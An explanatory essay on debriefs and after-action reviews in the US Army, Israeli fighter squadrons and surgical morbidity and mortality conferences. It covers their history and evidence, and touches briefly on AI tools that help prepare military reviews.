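# Debriefing and After-Action Review in Surgery, Aviation and the Military, and Its Use by AI Developers

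## What is a review after the event, and what is it for?

A debrief is a structured discussion, soon after an event, in which the people who took part work out what happened and what to change. Soldiers hold them after exercises, pilots after flights and surgical teams after operations. Other names for a debrief include critique, huddle, hotwash and after-action review (AAR), the US Army's term. Some reviews are slower and more formal. Hospital departments meet regularly to discuss patients who died, and investigators may spend months on a single air crash. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to review their failures too.

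After a patient falls on a hospital ward, the staff may soon gather for a "post-fall huddle". They work through a form about how the fall happened, record who attended and what they answered, and share the important points with others in the hospital. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018), a survey of debriefing across several professions, compares this with how some fire crews talk over every call they attend, whether a house fire, a car wreck or a medical emergency, without a form or a report. The leader sums up the call, and the crew goes through it in order, looking for what went well, what went wrong and what nearly went wrong. Firefighters may work in different places at the same incident, so perhaps nobody saw all of it, and the crew spends much of the talk putting the separate accounts together.

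### What counts as a debrief

Psychologists who study debriefs define the word more narrowly, by four elements. The participants must work some things out for themselves (active self-learning). The main purpose must be to improve, without grading or punishment (developmental intent). The discussion must be about particular events rather than someone's general ability (specific events). The information must come from more than one source, such as several members of a team, or one person plus an observer or a video recording (multiple sources). A meeting that lacks one of these elements may still be useful, but it is not a debrief in this sense.

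Some familiar practices resemble a review after the event but don't qualify as one. A yearly performance appraisal usually covers general ability rather than a specific event, and it also has the wrong purpose. Purpose affects what people are willing to say, and an employee whose pay depends on the conversation has good reason to keep quiet about a mistake. A coach who tells the players what they did wrong may be right about all of it, but the players have only listened. A surgeon who writes about the day's operation in a private diary is reflecting actively on a specific event in order to improve, but the only source is the surgeon's own memory, which may have missed the problem. If the surgeon goes through a video of the operation with a colleague, the exercise qualifies.

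A court inquiry is harder to distinguish from a debrief, because it examines one event in great detail and the judge hears many witnesses. But the judge usually has to settle who was responsible, and the people who were there answer other people's questions. Some public inquiries don't have to assign responsibility and exist only to prevent a repetition. Their intent is developmental, like a debrief's, but outsiders do the reasoning.

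Allen and colleagues themselves prefer a looser definition, roughly any work meeting in which people discuss a recent joint effort and try to learn from it, which suits a survey of what organisations do. The strict definition matters more for interpreting the evidence, because a much-cited estimate of how far debriefs improve performance covers only meetings with all four elements. The estimate is little evidence about meetings that are called debriefs but lack those elements, such as an "after-action review" in which the commander lectures for twenty minutes.

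### Debriefs, conferences and investigations

Reviews differ in how soon they happen, who takes part and what exists at the end that did not exist before.

| | Team debrief | Case conference | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Within minutes or hours of the event | At a fixed time, as part of the routine | Over months |
| Who takes part | Those who did the work, often with a facilitator who asks questions and does not grade them | A whole department, including many who had no part in the case | Investigators, often from outside, who interview those involved |
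| What it produces | An agreement on what to do differently, sometimes with no document at all | Lessons that colleagues can apply to their own cases | A written report with findings and recommendations |

The hospital's morbidity and mortality conference (M and M conference), where clinicians present deaths and complications to their colleagues, is the main example of the middle column. A crew that talks within the hour has fresh memories and can use the lesson on its next job, but it knows only what its members saw and can seldom change the equipment or the staffing. Investigators can test wreckage and demand records, and their recommendations can reach a manufacturer or a regulator, but by the time the report appears the people involved may have moved to other work. A serious event can go through all three kinds of review. The software industry's postmortem, a written review of an outage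 or other failure, doesn't fit neatly into any column because it produces a report, but the engineers who dealt with the failure often write it themselves, as in a debrief.

Crew resource management (CRM) often comes up in discussions of debriefing, but it is a form of training, not a review. It teaches crews to communicate, share work, challenge one another and catch errors. Allen and colleagues note that most CRM programmes include some instruction in debriefing. Hospitals that adapted CRM from aviation also adapted the debrief, though many teams debrief without any CRM training.

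### Psychological debriefing is something else

"Debriefing" can also mean psychological debriefing, which causes confusion. This is a session meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in people who have just been through something terrible. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, trace it to the First World War, when commanders gathered their soldiers after a battle to share stories and restore morale. In the 1980s Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the most widely used version, for groups of emergency workers. The group usually meets once, for one to three hours, ideally within three days of the event. Its members talk about what happened and how they reacted, and hear that such reactions are normal.

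Rose, Bisson and colleagues reviewed 15 randomised trials in Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* and found that a single debriefing session neither prevented PTSD nor reduced distress. In one trial, people who were debriefed had about two and a half times the odds of PTSD a year later. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop.

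Defenders of the practice reply that many of those trials departed from Mitchell's method by testing short sessions, led by people with little training, for individual accident victims instead of teams. This objection has some merit. Stileman and Jones therefore looked only at trauma at work, included studies with weaker designs, and still found no consistent benefit. The scoping review *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals* does list two trials in which soldiers improved slightly. Treatment guidelines have not changed, and Bandelow (2026), in *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, gives immediate debriefing the strongest negative recommendation on the scale.

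None of these trials tested whether a crew should review its work. In practice, reviewing the work and talking about feelings can overlap, since a surgical team that has just lost a patient may want to discuss grief as well as the drug that was given late. But if a facilitator turns the review into a compulsory discussion of feelings, the relevant evidence comes from the trauma trials, not from the studies that support debriefs.

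### Organisations that cannot learn by trial and error

Much of the thinking about why to review small events, when nobody has died, goes back to a project at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, had noticed that many catastrophes were partly caused by the way people organised their work. They decided to study organisations that could easily have had catastrophes but had not. Organisations that run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than expected eventually became known as high-reliability organisations.

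They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and the carriers puzzled them most. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how a carrier launches and lands fragile aircraft on a crowded, moving deck with a largely young and inexperienced crew that turns over almost completely about every forty months. The researchers came to see the ship as one gigantic school, where nearly everyone both teaches juniors and learns from seniors. They called the Navy's written flight procedures a "book of historical errors", because the rules mostly forbid things that have gone badly before. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck can halt flight operations, and must do so on seeing a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a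 sailor for a false alarm. This is close to what safety specialists call a just culture.

The ordinary way of learning, by trying something and seeing whether it fails, is too dangerous for such an organisation. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, lists the fear that "the first error will be the last trial" among the defining criteria. These organisations therefore need safer ways to learn. The first of five principles in Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) is a preoccupation with failure, which means that people treat any lapse, however small, as a symptom of something wrong with the whole system. They also distrust simple explanations, keep watch on front-line work, prepare to recover from surprises and let whoever knows most make the decisions, whatever that person's rank.

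Weick and Sutcliffe's main illustration is a fire that began in May 2000, when a crew started a planned burn of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico to clear material that might feed a worse fire later. Four planned burns nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. On the first night the crew could not put out the inner edge of the strip they had burned as a boundary. Around midnight the man in charge sent fifteen people down the mountain, ten of them from a crew that seemed exhausted, which left six. At three in the morning a dispatcher would not approve replacements without asking a supervisor. Each of these problems was small, but the fire escaped the next day. On Sunday high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes.

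The story is persuasive, perhaps more than it should be, because the reader knows how it ends. To judge how useful those warnings were, one would have to count the burns with tired crews and slow dispatchers that finished without trouble. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow similarly complains that accident investigators find conditions A and B at the plant that had the accident, blame them, and never visit the plants that had both and ran safely.

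### Perrow's objection

Perrow's larger and better-known objection to the Berkeley school is that accidents are bound to happen in some systems however hard people try. These systems are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow thought that nuclear power plants were both complex and tightly coupled, and that a few small failures would sooner or later combine and defeat their safeguards. He called the result a "normal accident", meaning that it was inescapable, not that it was common.

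His example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. This is a problem for anyone who believes in reviews, because the staff could have reviewed each earlier failure carefully and still have failed to foresee the combination.

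Perrow himself says, though, that the great majority of accidents are failures of single components, which people could have prevented, and he attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to large and avoidable mistakes. So even if he is right about Three Mile Island, reviews can still find many preventable causes. He thinks preventable accidents keep happening partly because of the reviews themselves, since investigators often have an interest in the answer and blaming an operator is cheaper than redesigning the plant.

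The evidence does not settle the dispute. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that some of the industries Perrow classed as most dangerous, including commercial aviation, have very low accident rates. They also point out that the Berkeley researchers' main examples were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and the aircraft carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, could usually delay or divert a landing. On this view, the risk depends on how engineers designed the particular system, and the crews' good habits may have worked partly because the system left time to correct mistakes. Roberts concedes that most research in the field starts with organisations the researchers already believe to be reliable, so it cannot easily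 show which habits made them so.

### Near misses

People in nuclear power and aviation investigate their accidents in great detail but have few of them, as the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) observes, so they also study events that almost became accidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer for hospital staff, describes a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed. He notices that they are not his and tells the nurse, but a more confused patient might have swallowed them.

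Definitions of "near miss" differ. PSNet's formal definition covers only harm avoided by chance, whereas the Institute of Medicine's *Near-Miss Analysis* (2004) also counts harm that someone deliberately prevented. In *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) asked health workers, regulators and people from other hazardous industries, and found no clear agreement on what the term means. The wider definition seems more useful for a review because it includes the rescue as well as the mistake. If someone noticed the wrong pills, the hospital can ask how to make that more likely next time.

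Near misses are also common. The Institute of Medicine committee estimated that they happen 7 to 100 times as often as events that harm a patient, so a single department can collect enough of them to see a pattern, whereas it might wait years for a second death of the same kind. People still have to interpret these small events, however. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations learn from rare events and warned that the methods they use do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

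Learning from near misses assumes that they have the same causes as disasters. Safety experts have believed this since the 1930s, mostly based on anecdotes. The Institute of Medicine committee found good support for it on the railways, where the failures behind near misses looked much like those behind serious train accidents. In the one medical study it cites, the evidence was mixed. Poor knowledge of the drug was a similar underlying cause of both near misses and harmful overdoses, but massive overdoses tended to remain near misses, while modest ones were more likely to reach the patient and do harm. A hospital that reviewed only its near misses would have found the right cause but learned little about which doses were hurting people.

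## How does the military after-action review work?

An army in peacetime has few battles to learn from, so it stages mock ones, in which a platoon can lose every soldier and try again the same day. A defeat is useful only if the soldiers can find out why they lost, and until the 1970s American soldiers often couldn't.

### From umpires to lasers

Human umpires decided the result of an exercise because nobody could say for certain who had shot whom. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) describes how an umpire would judge an assault by the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the fighting ended, the senior umpire announced an outcome and lectured the unit on its tactics. The soldiers often doubted the verdict and resented the lecture.

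The Army already had a better model in the group interviews that the historian S. L. A. Marshall held during the Second World War. Marshall could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he gathered the men who had fought as soon as the shooting stopped and led them through the events with questions. By the end of the war, he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

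In 1971 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, ordered a board of officers to look for better ways to train units. The board wanted lasers that would register hits, but these would take at least twelve years to develop and issue, so the Army's behavioural research institute built a stopgap. Each soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To shoot an opponent, he read the opponent's number through the telescope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller, whose counterpart on the other side declared the opponent a casualty. Both sides now had a record of hits that didn't depend on an umpire's opinion. In early trials the soldiers gathered of their own accord to work out what had happened, and in the mid-1970s the institute's researchers built the first after-action reviews around such discussions. Several studies found that the new training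 worked, but none tested the review separately from the more realistic mock battle.

The laser equipment arrived in 1980, and two years later the Army began using it in mock battles at the National Training Center in the Californian desert. Instruments there recorded much of the fighting, and a permanent opposing force played the enemy. Expert observer-controllers from outside the visiting unit followed and observed it, and led its reviews. The AAR spread from there to the rest of the Army. *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (Garvin, 2000) describes the Army as one of the few organisations to have made this kind of group reflection standard procedure.

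The Army's 1993 manual, TC 25-20, defined the AAR as a professional discussion in which soldiers "discover for themselves" what happened, why, and how to do better. The current manual, TC 7-0.1, was the first in a series (U.S. Army, *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0*, 2025). Three more circulars, on other parts of training, completed the series (U.S. Army, *The Training Management Directorate underneath the Combined Arms Command*, 2026). The basic steps of the review have hardly changed since 1993. Leaders plan it, prepare it, hold it and follow it up.

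### Before the meeting

Leaders start planning a formal AAR six to eight weeks before the exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013). They decide which tasks the review will cover, who will observe them and when the exercise will stop for discussion. They also look up the Army's published standard for each task, so the unit knows what good performance means before anyone knows the result. This makes people less likely to judge a plan by how it turned out.

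The Army tells commanders to put experience above rank when choosing observers. A staff sergeant who has served as a tank platoon sergeant makes a better observer of a tank platoon than a more senior sergeant who has not. Observers read every order the unit issues so that they know what it is trying to do, and they work out where to stand to see the most important moments. They write down what they see and hear, with the time, place and names, and later use the times to merge their notes into one account.

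### The meeting

The group reviews what was supposed to happen, then establishes what did happen. It works out what went right or wrong, and why, and decides how to do the task next time. It should also name who will make each change. A platoon needs 30 to 45 minutes, a company about an hour, and a battalion about two hours. Establishing what happened can easily use up that time. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) describes a handbook at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana that told observer-controllers to spend a quarter of the meeting on what happened, a quarter on why, and half on how to fix it.

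The facilitator usually establishes what happened by taking events in order and asking people at every level what they saw. Soldiers from the opposing force are especially useful because they know when they first spotted the unit and how many of its shots hit them.

A formal AAR needs a prepared site, maps or a terrain model, perhaps video, and people to set up, while an informal one needs almost nothing. In the Army's example, a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post stops where it is, and the squad leader lays out pinecones to represent the soldiers. They talk through the engagement from start to finish and agree on what to change. This review is less thorough, but the squad can use the lesson in the same exercise.

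In either kind, the facilitator is supposed to ask questions rather than lecture. The Army's main reason is that soldiers learn and remember more when they work out for themselves what went wrong, though it gives no data for this in the guide. A second argument is that the facilitator doesn't know the answer. This seems stronger to me on its face because it doesn't depend on a theory of memory.

The review relies on participants' accounts because an observer sees the battle from only one spot, and only the driver knows why the tank stopped. The order of speakers also matters. Salter and Klein noticed that a platoon leader, asked to describe the mission, would always get it right. A driver might describe something quite different, which would show everyone that the plan never reached the drivers.

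### One failed attack, step by step

Morrison and Meliza describe a fictional tank company whose attack fails. One platoon has to cross open ground while another is supposed to be in position to fire on the enemy if the crossing goes badly. The crossing platoon comes under attack, no covering fire arrives, and the enemy destroys it.

The review begins with the plan, which the company agrees implied a covering task for the other platoon. Someone then points out that the covering platoon reached its position late. Many reviews would stop there and conclude that the platoon was slow, which is true but leads only to the advice to be faster next time.

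Elsewhere Morrison and Meliza describe a computer display that sets out the events of an exercise on a timeline, and might show that a late unit had made many long halts. Suppose that this company has such a display, and that both platoon leaders answer frankly. The questioning might go like this:

| Question | Answer | What the company could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Why was there no covering fire? | The covering platoon was late. | Tell it to hurry. |
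| Why was it late? | It drove fast enough but made several long halts. | Tell it not to stop. |
| Why did it halt? | Its leader was checking a route he had never rehearsed. | Rehearse the route before moving. |
| Why did the other platoon cross anyway? | The order gave a time for crossing, and its leader assumed that the cover was in place. | Cross only when the covering platoon reports that it is ready. |

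Rehearsing the route would deal with this particular delay, but waiting for the report is probably the better fix because it would also protect the crossing platoon if the covering tanks broke down or ran into a minefield. The company writes the rule to wait into its standing procedures, names someone to brief the crews, and runs the attack again. If the crossing platoon waits for the report and the enemy still destroys it, the company has identified the wrong cause, or only one of several.

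### The opposing force

Units that visit the National Training Center hold AARs too, but the centre's opposing force has developed the method further. *Learning in the Thick of It* (Darling, Parry and Moore, 2005) describes this force as a brigade of 2,500 soldiers that fought a fresh, better-equipped brigade of more than 4,000 every month. It almost always won, even though it lost a third of its leaders each year to routine transfers.

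The brigade's reviews start before the battle. The commander writes down the task, its purpose, his thinking and the result he wants, and each subordinate leader repeats the mission back to him. They then rehearse on a scale model of the battlefield, stepping onto the sand to show where they expect to be in each phase. This gives them predictions to check against what happens in the battle. Each unit holds a review straight after every significant phase, sometimes for ten minutes around the hood of a vehicle, so the brigade may hold dozens in a week. The rules include "No thin skins" and "Leave your stripes at the door", and senior leaders admit their own mistakes first. At the end, the commander picks the two or three lessons most likely to matter in the next fight.

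In one battle the brigade had to guard munitions in a cave complex. The attacking infantry took the route the brigade's commanders least expected, the scouts were slow to report the change, and much of the brigade's firepower arrived too late. The obvious lesson was to hit infantry before they got out of their trucks, but the leaders regarded that as only a start. The scouts still had to work out where to watch from, and the staff had to work out how to use a sighting to direct accurate artillery fire at a moving target in the dark. Then they had to try it. The brigade considers a lesson learned only once soldiers have changed what they do and seen that the change works.

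The opposing force's winning record is weaker evidence for the reviews than it looks, because the force fought every month on ground it knew better than the visiting units did. Moore, one of the article's three authors, is also a former commander of the force. The article's best evidence is that a National Guard unit later took over the role, kept up the reviews and satisfied the Army. But that unit had fought alongside the old one for ten years, so it had learned much more from it than how to run reviews.

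### Fighter pilots and the cockpit camera

Air forces developed their own debrief. Israeli pilots used to sit around after a mission and tell one another stories about it, according to a talk by the organisational psychologist Micha Popper reported on the blog Running a Hospital (2013). Later, they could check their stories against recordings. *How Organizations Learn* (Ron, Lipshitz and Popper, 2006) studied how one Israeli F-16 squadron used such recordings.

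A flight there lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the debrief takes about 45. The pilots and navigators who flew together review the video from each cockpit, looking for errors, their causes and what the pilot could have done instead. One airman estimated that without the video they would miss about 40% of what had happened. The day ends with an hour-long session for the whole squadron, using clips the pilots choose themselves. Outside wartime, these reviews take up 40 to 50% of a flying day.

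The pilot who led the flight also leads the debrief. The squadron does not assign that job by rank, so a fairly junior pilot may take a superior through his mistakes. Rank doesn't protect anyone from criticism, although the opinions of pilots with more flying hours carry more weight. In the evening session, pilots have to explain their own errors convincingly, not just admit them, in front of 40 or 50 colleagues.

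The squadron commander also uses that session to reprimand people who have broken safety rules. He knew this conflicted with the strict definition of a debrief, which rules out punishment. He told the researchers that if he fined people for every error they would stop disclosing them, and that if he never disciplined anyone they would conclude that anything goes. Pilots spoke of learning to "fly the post-flight review", meaning to fly in a way that would look good on the screen later. That may make them careful, but it could also make them cautious about trying anything new. They thought they learned more in the small debriefs than in the big one. Ron and colleagues attribute the pilots' ability to take such public criticism mainly to resilience, shared values and a long training that weeds out many candidates. If an organisation copied only the public criticism, its members could easily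 stay silent about their errors.

The study is based on interviews with 13 volunteers from a squadron that the researchers chose partly because its commander seemed likely to cooperate. Flight-school instructors who answered a questionnaire mostly agreed with the findings. Nobody measured whether the debriefs improved the flying, and one interviewee said some pilots left the debriefs and didn't use the lessons at all.

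### Lectures, reports and filed lessons

Despite the many manuals, there are few detailed accounts of how AARs work during live field exercises, as *From Cadet to Commander* (2025) notes. Salter and Klein provide one of the better descriptions of the meetings. They watched 40 platoon and company reviews, most of them on video, at the training centre in Louisiana. The observer-controllers knew the steps and wanted to help, and some were excellent. But many talked too much, often because they had prepared slides and felt obliged to show them all. One asked whether the unit had taken any detainees and still discussed the topic after hearing that it had not.

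Earlier counts showed a similar pattern. In six taped reviews of command-staff exercises, the leaders made 1,959 comments and asked 354 questions, or about five and a half comments per question. Units participated most in the reviews where the leader asked the most questions. Another researcher studied tapes of platoon and company reviews and found high participation in only a quarter of them. The observer-controllers in Louisiana had been trained to lead reviews, so units that run their own may well do worse.

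Companies took up the AAR after Shell began trying it in 1998, on the advice of a retired general on its board. Darling and colleagues looked at more than a dozen corporations, nonprofits and government agencies that ran such reviews, and found that few learned much from them. One manufacturer was reviewing a project that had failed for the third time. Several hours in, a leader who had read the earlier reports realised that the team was discovering the same mistakes again. At a telecoms company, project managers reviewed everything rigorously and added a new check for each problem, until the checks caused delays. A public agency sent its project leaders a questionnaire at the end of projects that had run for years, and the few who filled it in mostly wrote that things had gone very well.

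Darling and colleagues blame three misunderstandings: companies treat the AAR as a single meeting, as a report for other people, or as an inquest on a failure, where everyone mainly wants to avoid blame. They recommend that the team holding the review be the first to benefit from it, and that the team also meet before the work starts to write down what it expects and what it has learned from similar jobs. The cases come from consultants who advise on such reviews, but others have made the same complaint. ELInfoNet's *A Better Approach to After-Action Reviews* (2023) summarises an article that found businesses still often treat the reviews as a formality. The management writer Peter Senge thinks nearly every corporate attempt has reduced the AAR to "a sterile technique". Army Operational Knowledge Management's *After Action Reviews*, a fact sheet for soldiers, quotes that remark and includes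 a question about whether Army units have done the same.

Passing lessons on to people who weren't there is harder still. The U.S. Army (2022), in its lessons-learned regulation, tells leaders at every level to gather lessons, share them quickly and build them into how the force works. It also publishes collections of lessons. One of these, *FY 25 Mission Command Training Program* (Mower, Sabella and colleagues, 2026), sets out the main observations from a year of exercises for the staffs of large formations. Most lessons never become Army-wide rules, and many shouldn't. Darling and colleagues explain that the Army separates doctrine, which changes rarely and applies to everyone, from local techniques, which each leader collects and which may not suit a neighbouring unit.

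Writing a lesson down also doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. *Discerning the quality of organizational learning* compares four reviews of accidents in an elite Israeli combat unit, two successful and two unsuccessful. The lessons became part of how the unit worked only where its members had come to believe in them. Four cases from one unit can't establish a general rule, but testing each lesson in the next battle, as the opposing force does, would be one way to convince people.

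### Drones, dashboards and AI

Complaints in recent military assessments resemble those of the 1970s. In *Updating the After Action Review* (Modern War Institute, 2025), Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Bourke describes reviews in which events blur together and opinions drive the discussion. Training centres collect plenty of data, he writes, but more often than not it goes unused after reaching the analysis office. At the Army's training centre for the Pacific, he developed a tool that lets observers file reports on digital forms and updates charts of the unit's performance during the exercise. The Army plans to use it at its other centres, and Bourke's team was working on linking it to approved AI applications. He calls the first trial a great success but does not compare units with and without the tool.

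An infantry battalion in Hawaii accidentally produced a rough comparison of training with and without film. *The Game Tape Shows All* (Borawski and McCurry, 2025) describes how the battalion filmed platoons from a drone during live-fire training and showed each platoon its own film. Only the platoon attended, and its own leaders ran the session, so that everyone would feel able to speak. The first company to train had no film because the drone was not yet cleared to fly. The officers say the next two companies learned faster, but they report no measurements, and those companies also trained later, when the trainers had had more practice.

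Preparation is still the slowest part of a formal AAR. Mamula (2026), in *Reducing Manual Reconstruction in AAR*, finds that this preparation depends heavily on evaluators' notes, reconstruction by hand and repeated arguments about what happened. AI could help with that work. Breaking Defense's *Saab developing minimally viable AI-assisted after-action review platform* (2025) describes a chatbot from the Swedish arms company Saab that uses location data and other sensor data from an exercise. Users enter their goals beforehand and can then ask how a particular platoon performed, and the chatbot lists what succeeded and what did not, measured against those goals. Saab planned a first version for mid-2026, and one of its managers promised that the system would not miss things.

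The chatbot will miss some things. Location data can show that a platoon halted for nine minutes, but not that its leader was unsure of the route, unless he said so over a recorded radio channel. Using the chatbot's answer to start the discussion saves the observers hours of work. But if the answer replaces the discussion, the soldiers are again just being told how they did, as they were by umpires, though the answer draws on much more information than an umpire had.

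The U.S. Army's *Army researchers unlock the power of performance data to enhance Soldier lethality* (2026) describes a searchable database from the Army's research laboratory that stores trainers' written assessments alongside the sensor records, because the assessments help explain soldiers' choices. Its designers intend it more for finding trends across many brigades and for research on AI than for the review a platoon holds the same evening.

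## How do surgeons review deaths and complications?

Surgeons have traditionally reviewed their failures at their department's morbidity and mortality (M and M) conference. Unlike a platoon, which can refight a lost mock battle the same afternoon, a surgeon operates on a patient once and may not know for months whether the operation worked. The conference was influenced a good deal by a Boston surgeon who thought his colleagues didn't know how their patients had fared and had little reason to find out.

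### Codman's end results

Ernest Codman worked at Massachusetts General Hospital at the start of the twentieth century. He wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to see whether the treatment had worked and, if not, to ask why. He called this the end result system. The hospital would keep a card for each patient, with the symptoms, the diagnosis the surgeon acted on, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards. Codman (1918), in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency*, estimated that the head of a 60-bed service could review the week's cards in an hour.

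In 1911 Codman opened his own 12-bed hospital to try the system, and over five years he published a summary of all 337 cases. He marked a cause beside each imperfect result: an error of skill, judgement, care or diagnosis, the patient's disease, or the patient's refusal of treatment. He called accidents that nobody knew how to prevent "calamities". His first patient was a man of 35 with painful indigestion. Codman diagnosed an ulcer, opened the abdomen, found no ulcer and took out a normal appendix. The man was well three years later, but Codman still marked the case as an error of diagnosis. After a woman died following a gallbladder operation, he wrote that he had made an error of skill "of the most gross character", according to *Proto*, Massachusetts General's magazine (2015). A British reviewer of his work knew of no other hospital that had published the result of every case (*A Study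 of the "End Result" System*, 1918).

His analysis was less sound than his record-keeping. Five of his own patients died in the hospital, and he counted all five deaths as errors of judgement "because they resulted in failure". But all five were in great pain with little chance of recovery, and a decision to offer such a patient an operation can be sound even if the patient dies. Elsewhere he was too lenient with himself, and concluded from his list of technical errors that the hospital needed more patients, not more skill. He admitted that readers had to take his word for all of it.

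He lost far more by campaigning for the system than by keeping the records. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General to protest promotion by seniority, then applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than his seniors' patients. The hospital ignored his application. In January 1915, while chairing a meeting of the local surgical society, he unveiled a six-foot cartoon of an ostrich, representing the patients, with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to the leaders of Harvard and the hospital. The society made him resign as chairman, Harvard dropped him from its medical faculty, and his income fell by nearly 40% over the next year. He returned from the First World War deeply in debt and could not reopen his hospital. Massachusetts General reinstated him in 1929.

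Warshaw (2014), who told much of this story in a presidential address to the American College of Surgeons, thinks Codman was right to want outcomes measured but wrong to try to shame people into doing it. Margo (2024), in *Ernest A. Codman and the idea of medical accountability*, adds that those who returned to the idea after the Second World War agreed that hospitals should record outcomes but thought Codman had focused blame too narrowly. Codman had recognised part of the problem himself, warning that a chief who criticised his juniors as severely as Codman had criticised himself would soon lose the spirit that successful work depends on.

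### From the cards to the conference

Warshaw regards Codman's ratings as the basis of the modern M and M conference. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (de Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) dates the practice to the early twentieth century, when surgeons and anaesthetists began to discuss complicated cases at regular meetings. But Codman followed every patient and published the results, whereas most departments choose a few cases that went badly and discuss them in private.

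In the United States the conference is part of surgeons' training. After medical school, doctors spend several years as residents, treating hospital patients under supervision. Since 1983 the national accrediting body has required every residency programme to have some way of reviewing cases, according to Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*. The body doesn't prescribe a format, and formats vary widely. *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery*, a Canadian review by Slater, Sekhon and colleagues (2020), cites published figures in which about 60% of surgical conferences met weekly, residents presented the cases in 60%, and a senior doctor moderated 56%.

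American surgeons can speak fairly freely at these meetings because of a legal protection called peer-review privilege. A patient who sues can normally demand the hospital's documents, but nearly every state has a law that keeps the records of peer review, in which doctors assess their colleagues' work, out of malpractice suits. A federal court gave the usual reason in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which was that doctors would not criticise one another's work frankly if a patient's lawyer could later read what they had said. The privilege covers the discussion, not the underlying facts, so the patient can still obtain the medical record and question a nurse about what she saw. Because the details differ between states, hospitals often run the conference under a formal peer-review committee and restrict who sees the papers. A 2005 federal law also protects safety reports that hospitals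 prepare for approved outside organisations.

Because these reviews are confidential, an injured patient may never learn what the doctors concluded. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful incidents. Codman would probably have supported them. He wrote that publishing his results discouraged him from deceiving anyone, while the privacy of the large hospitals encouraged deception. Surgeons may well admit more in private, but privacy may also make it easier for a hospital to do nothing about what they admit.

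### One complication, reviewed twice

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a 68-year-old woman's colon because of cancer and joins the two ends. On the third night her heart rate rises to 118. The nurse phones the resident on duty, who is assisting at an emergency operation and orders fluids and a painkiller. She seems a little better in the morning. On the fifth day she is feverish and confused, and a scan shows that the join has leaked. The surgeon operates again. She survives, but spends two weeks in intensive care and leaves hospital with a bag to collect waste from her bowel.

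In a traditional conference, a senior resident picks a case because it is instructive, and the resident who took the call presents it. He spends most of his ten minutes on the patient's medical history and the first operation. A senior surgeon then asks what a fast heart rate means three days after a bowel join, and the resident answers that it means a leak until someone proves otherwise. When the surgeon asks why he did not order a scan, he says that he should have. The surgeon who operated says that the patient was his responsibility and that he should have told the resident to ring him. The meeting classifies the case as an error of judgement that delayed the diagnosis, and agrees that it was preventable. The lesson is to suspect a leak sooner, but nobody writes down an action to follow up.

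The residents have learned something useful and will probably remember it. But nobody asked where the resident was when the phone rang. He was in the operating theatre, and being more suspicious would not have let him leave.

A structured conference might handle the same case differently. The department reviews every unplanned return to the operating theatre within 30 days, so nobody has to decide whether this case is interesting enough. The moderator speaks to the nurse and the resident beforehand and invites them both. He opens by saying that the meeting is not meant to assign blame. The resident describes the event in one sentence, shows a timeline on a single slide, and then discusses the factors that may have contributed.

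The nurse says she was worried, but the instructions on the ward's chart were to call the senior surgeon only if the blood pressure fell, and it hadn't. The resident had never met the patient, and his handover sheet listed her as routine. The surgeon says the join had been difficult and that he did not write this down. The moderator asks whether another resident would have done better that night. The group thinks probably not, classifies the event as a departure from accepted care, and lists the chart, the handover and the night cover as causes.

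The ward's lead nurse agrees to change the chart by the end of the month, so that a persistently fast heart rate after a bowel join is enough reason to call the senior surgeon. The surgeon will add a line about difficult joins to the handover sheet. Two months later, the moderator reports how many calls the new rule led to and how quickly those patients had a scan. If most of the calls were about patients who were only in pain, the department may need a different threshold. Night cover is harder to change because the department may not control the money for it, so the moderator takes it to the hospital's quality committee.

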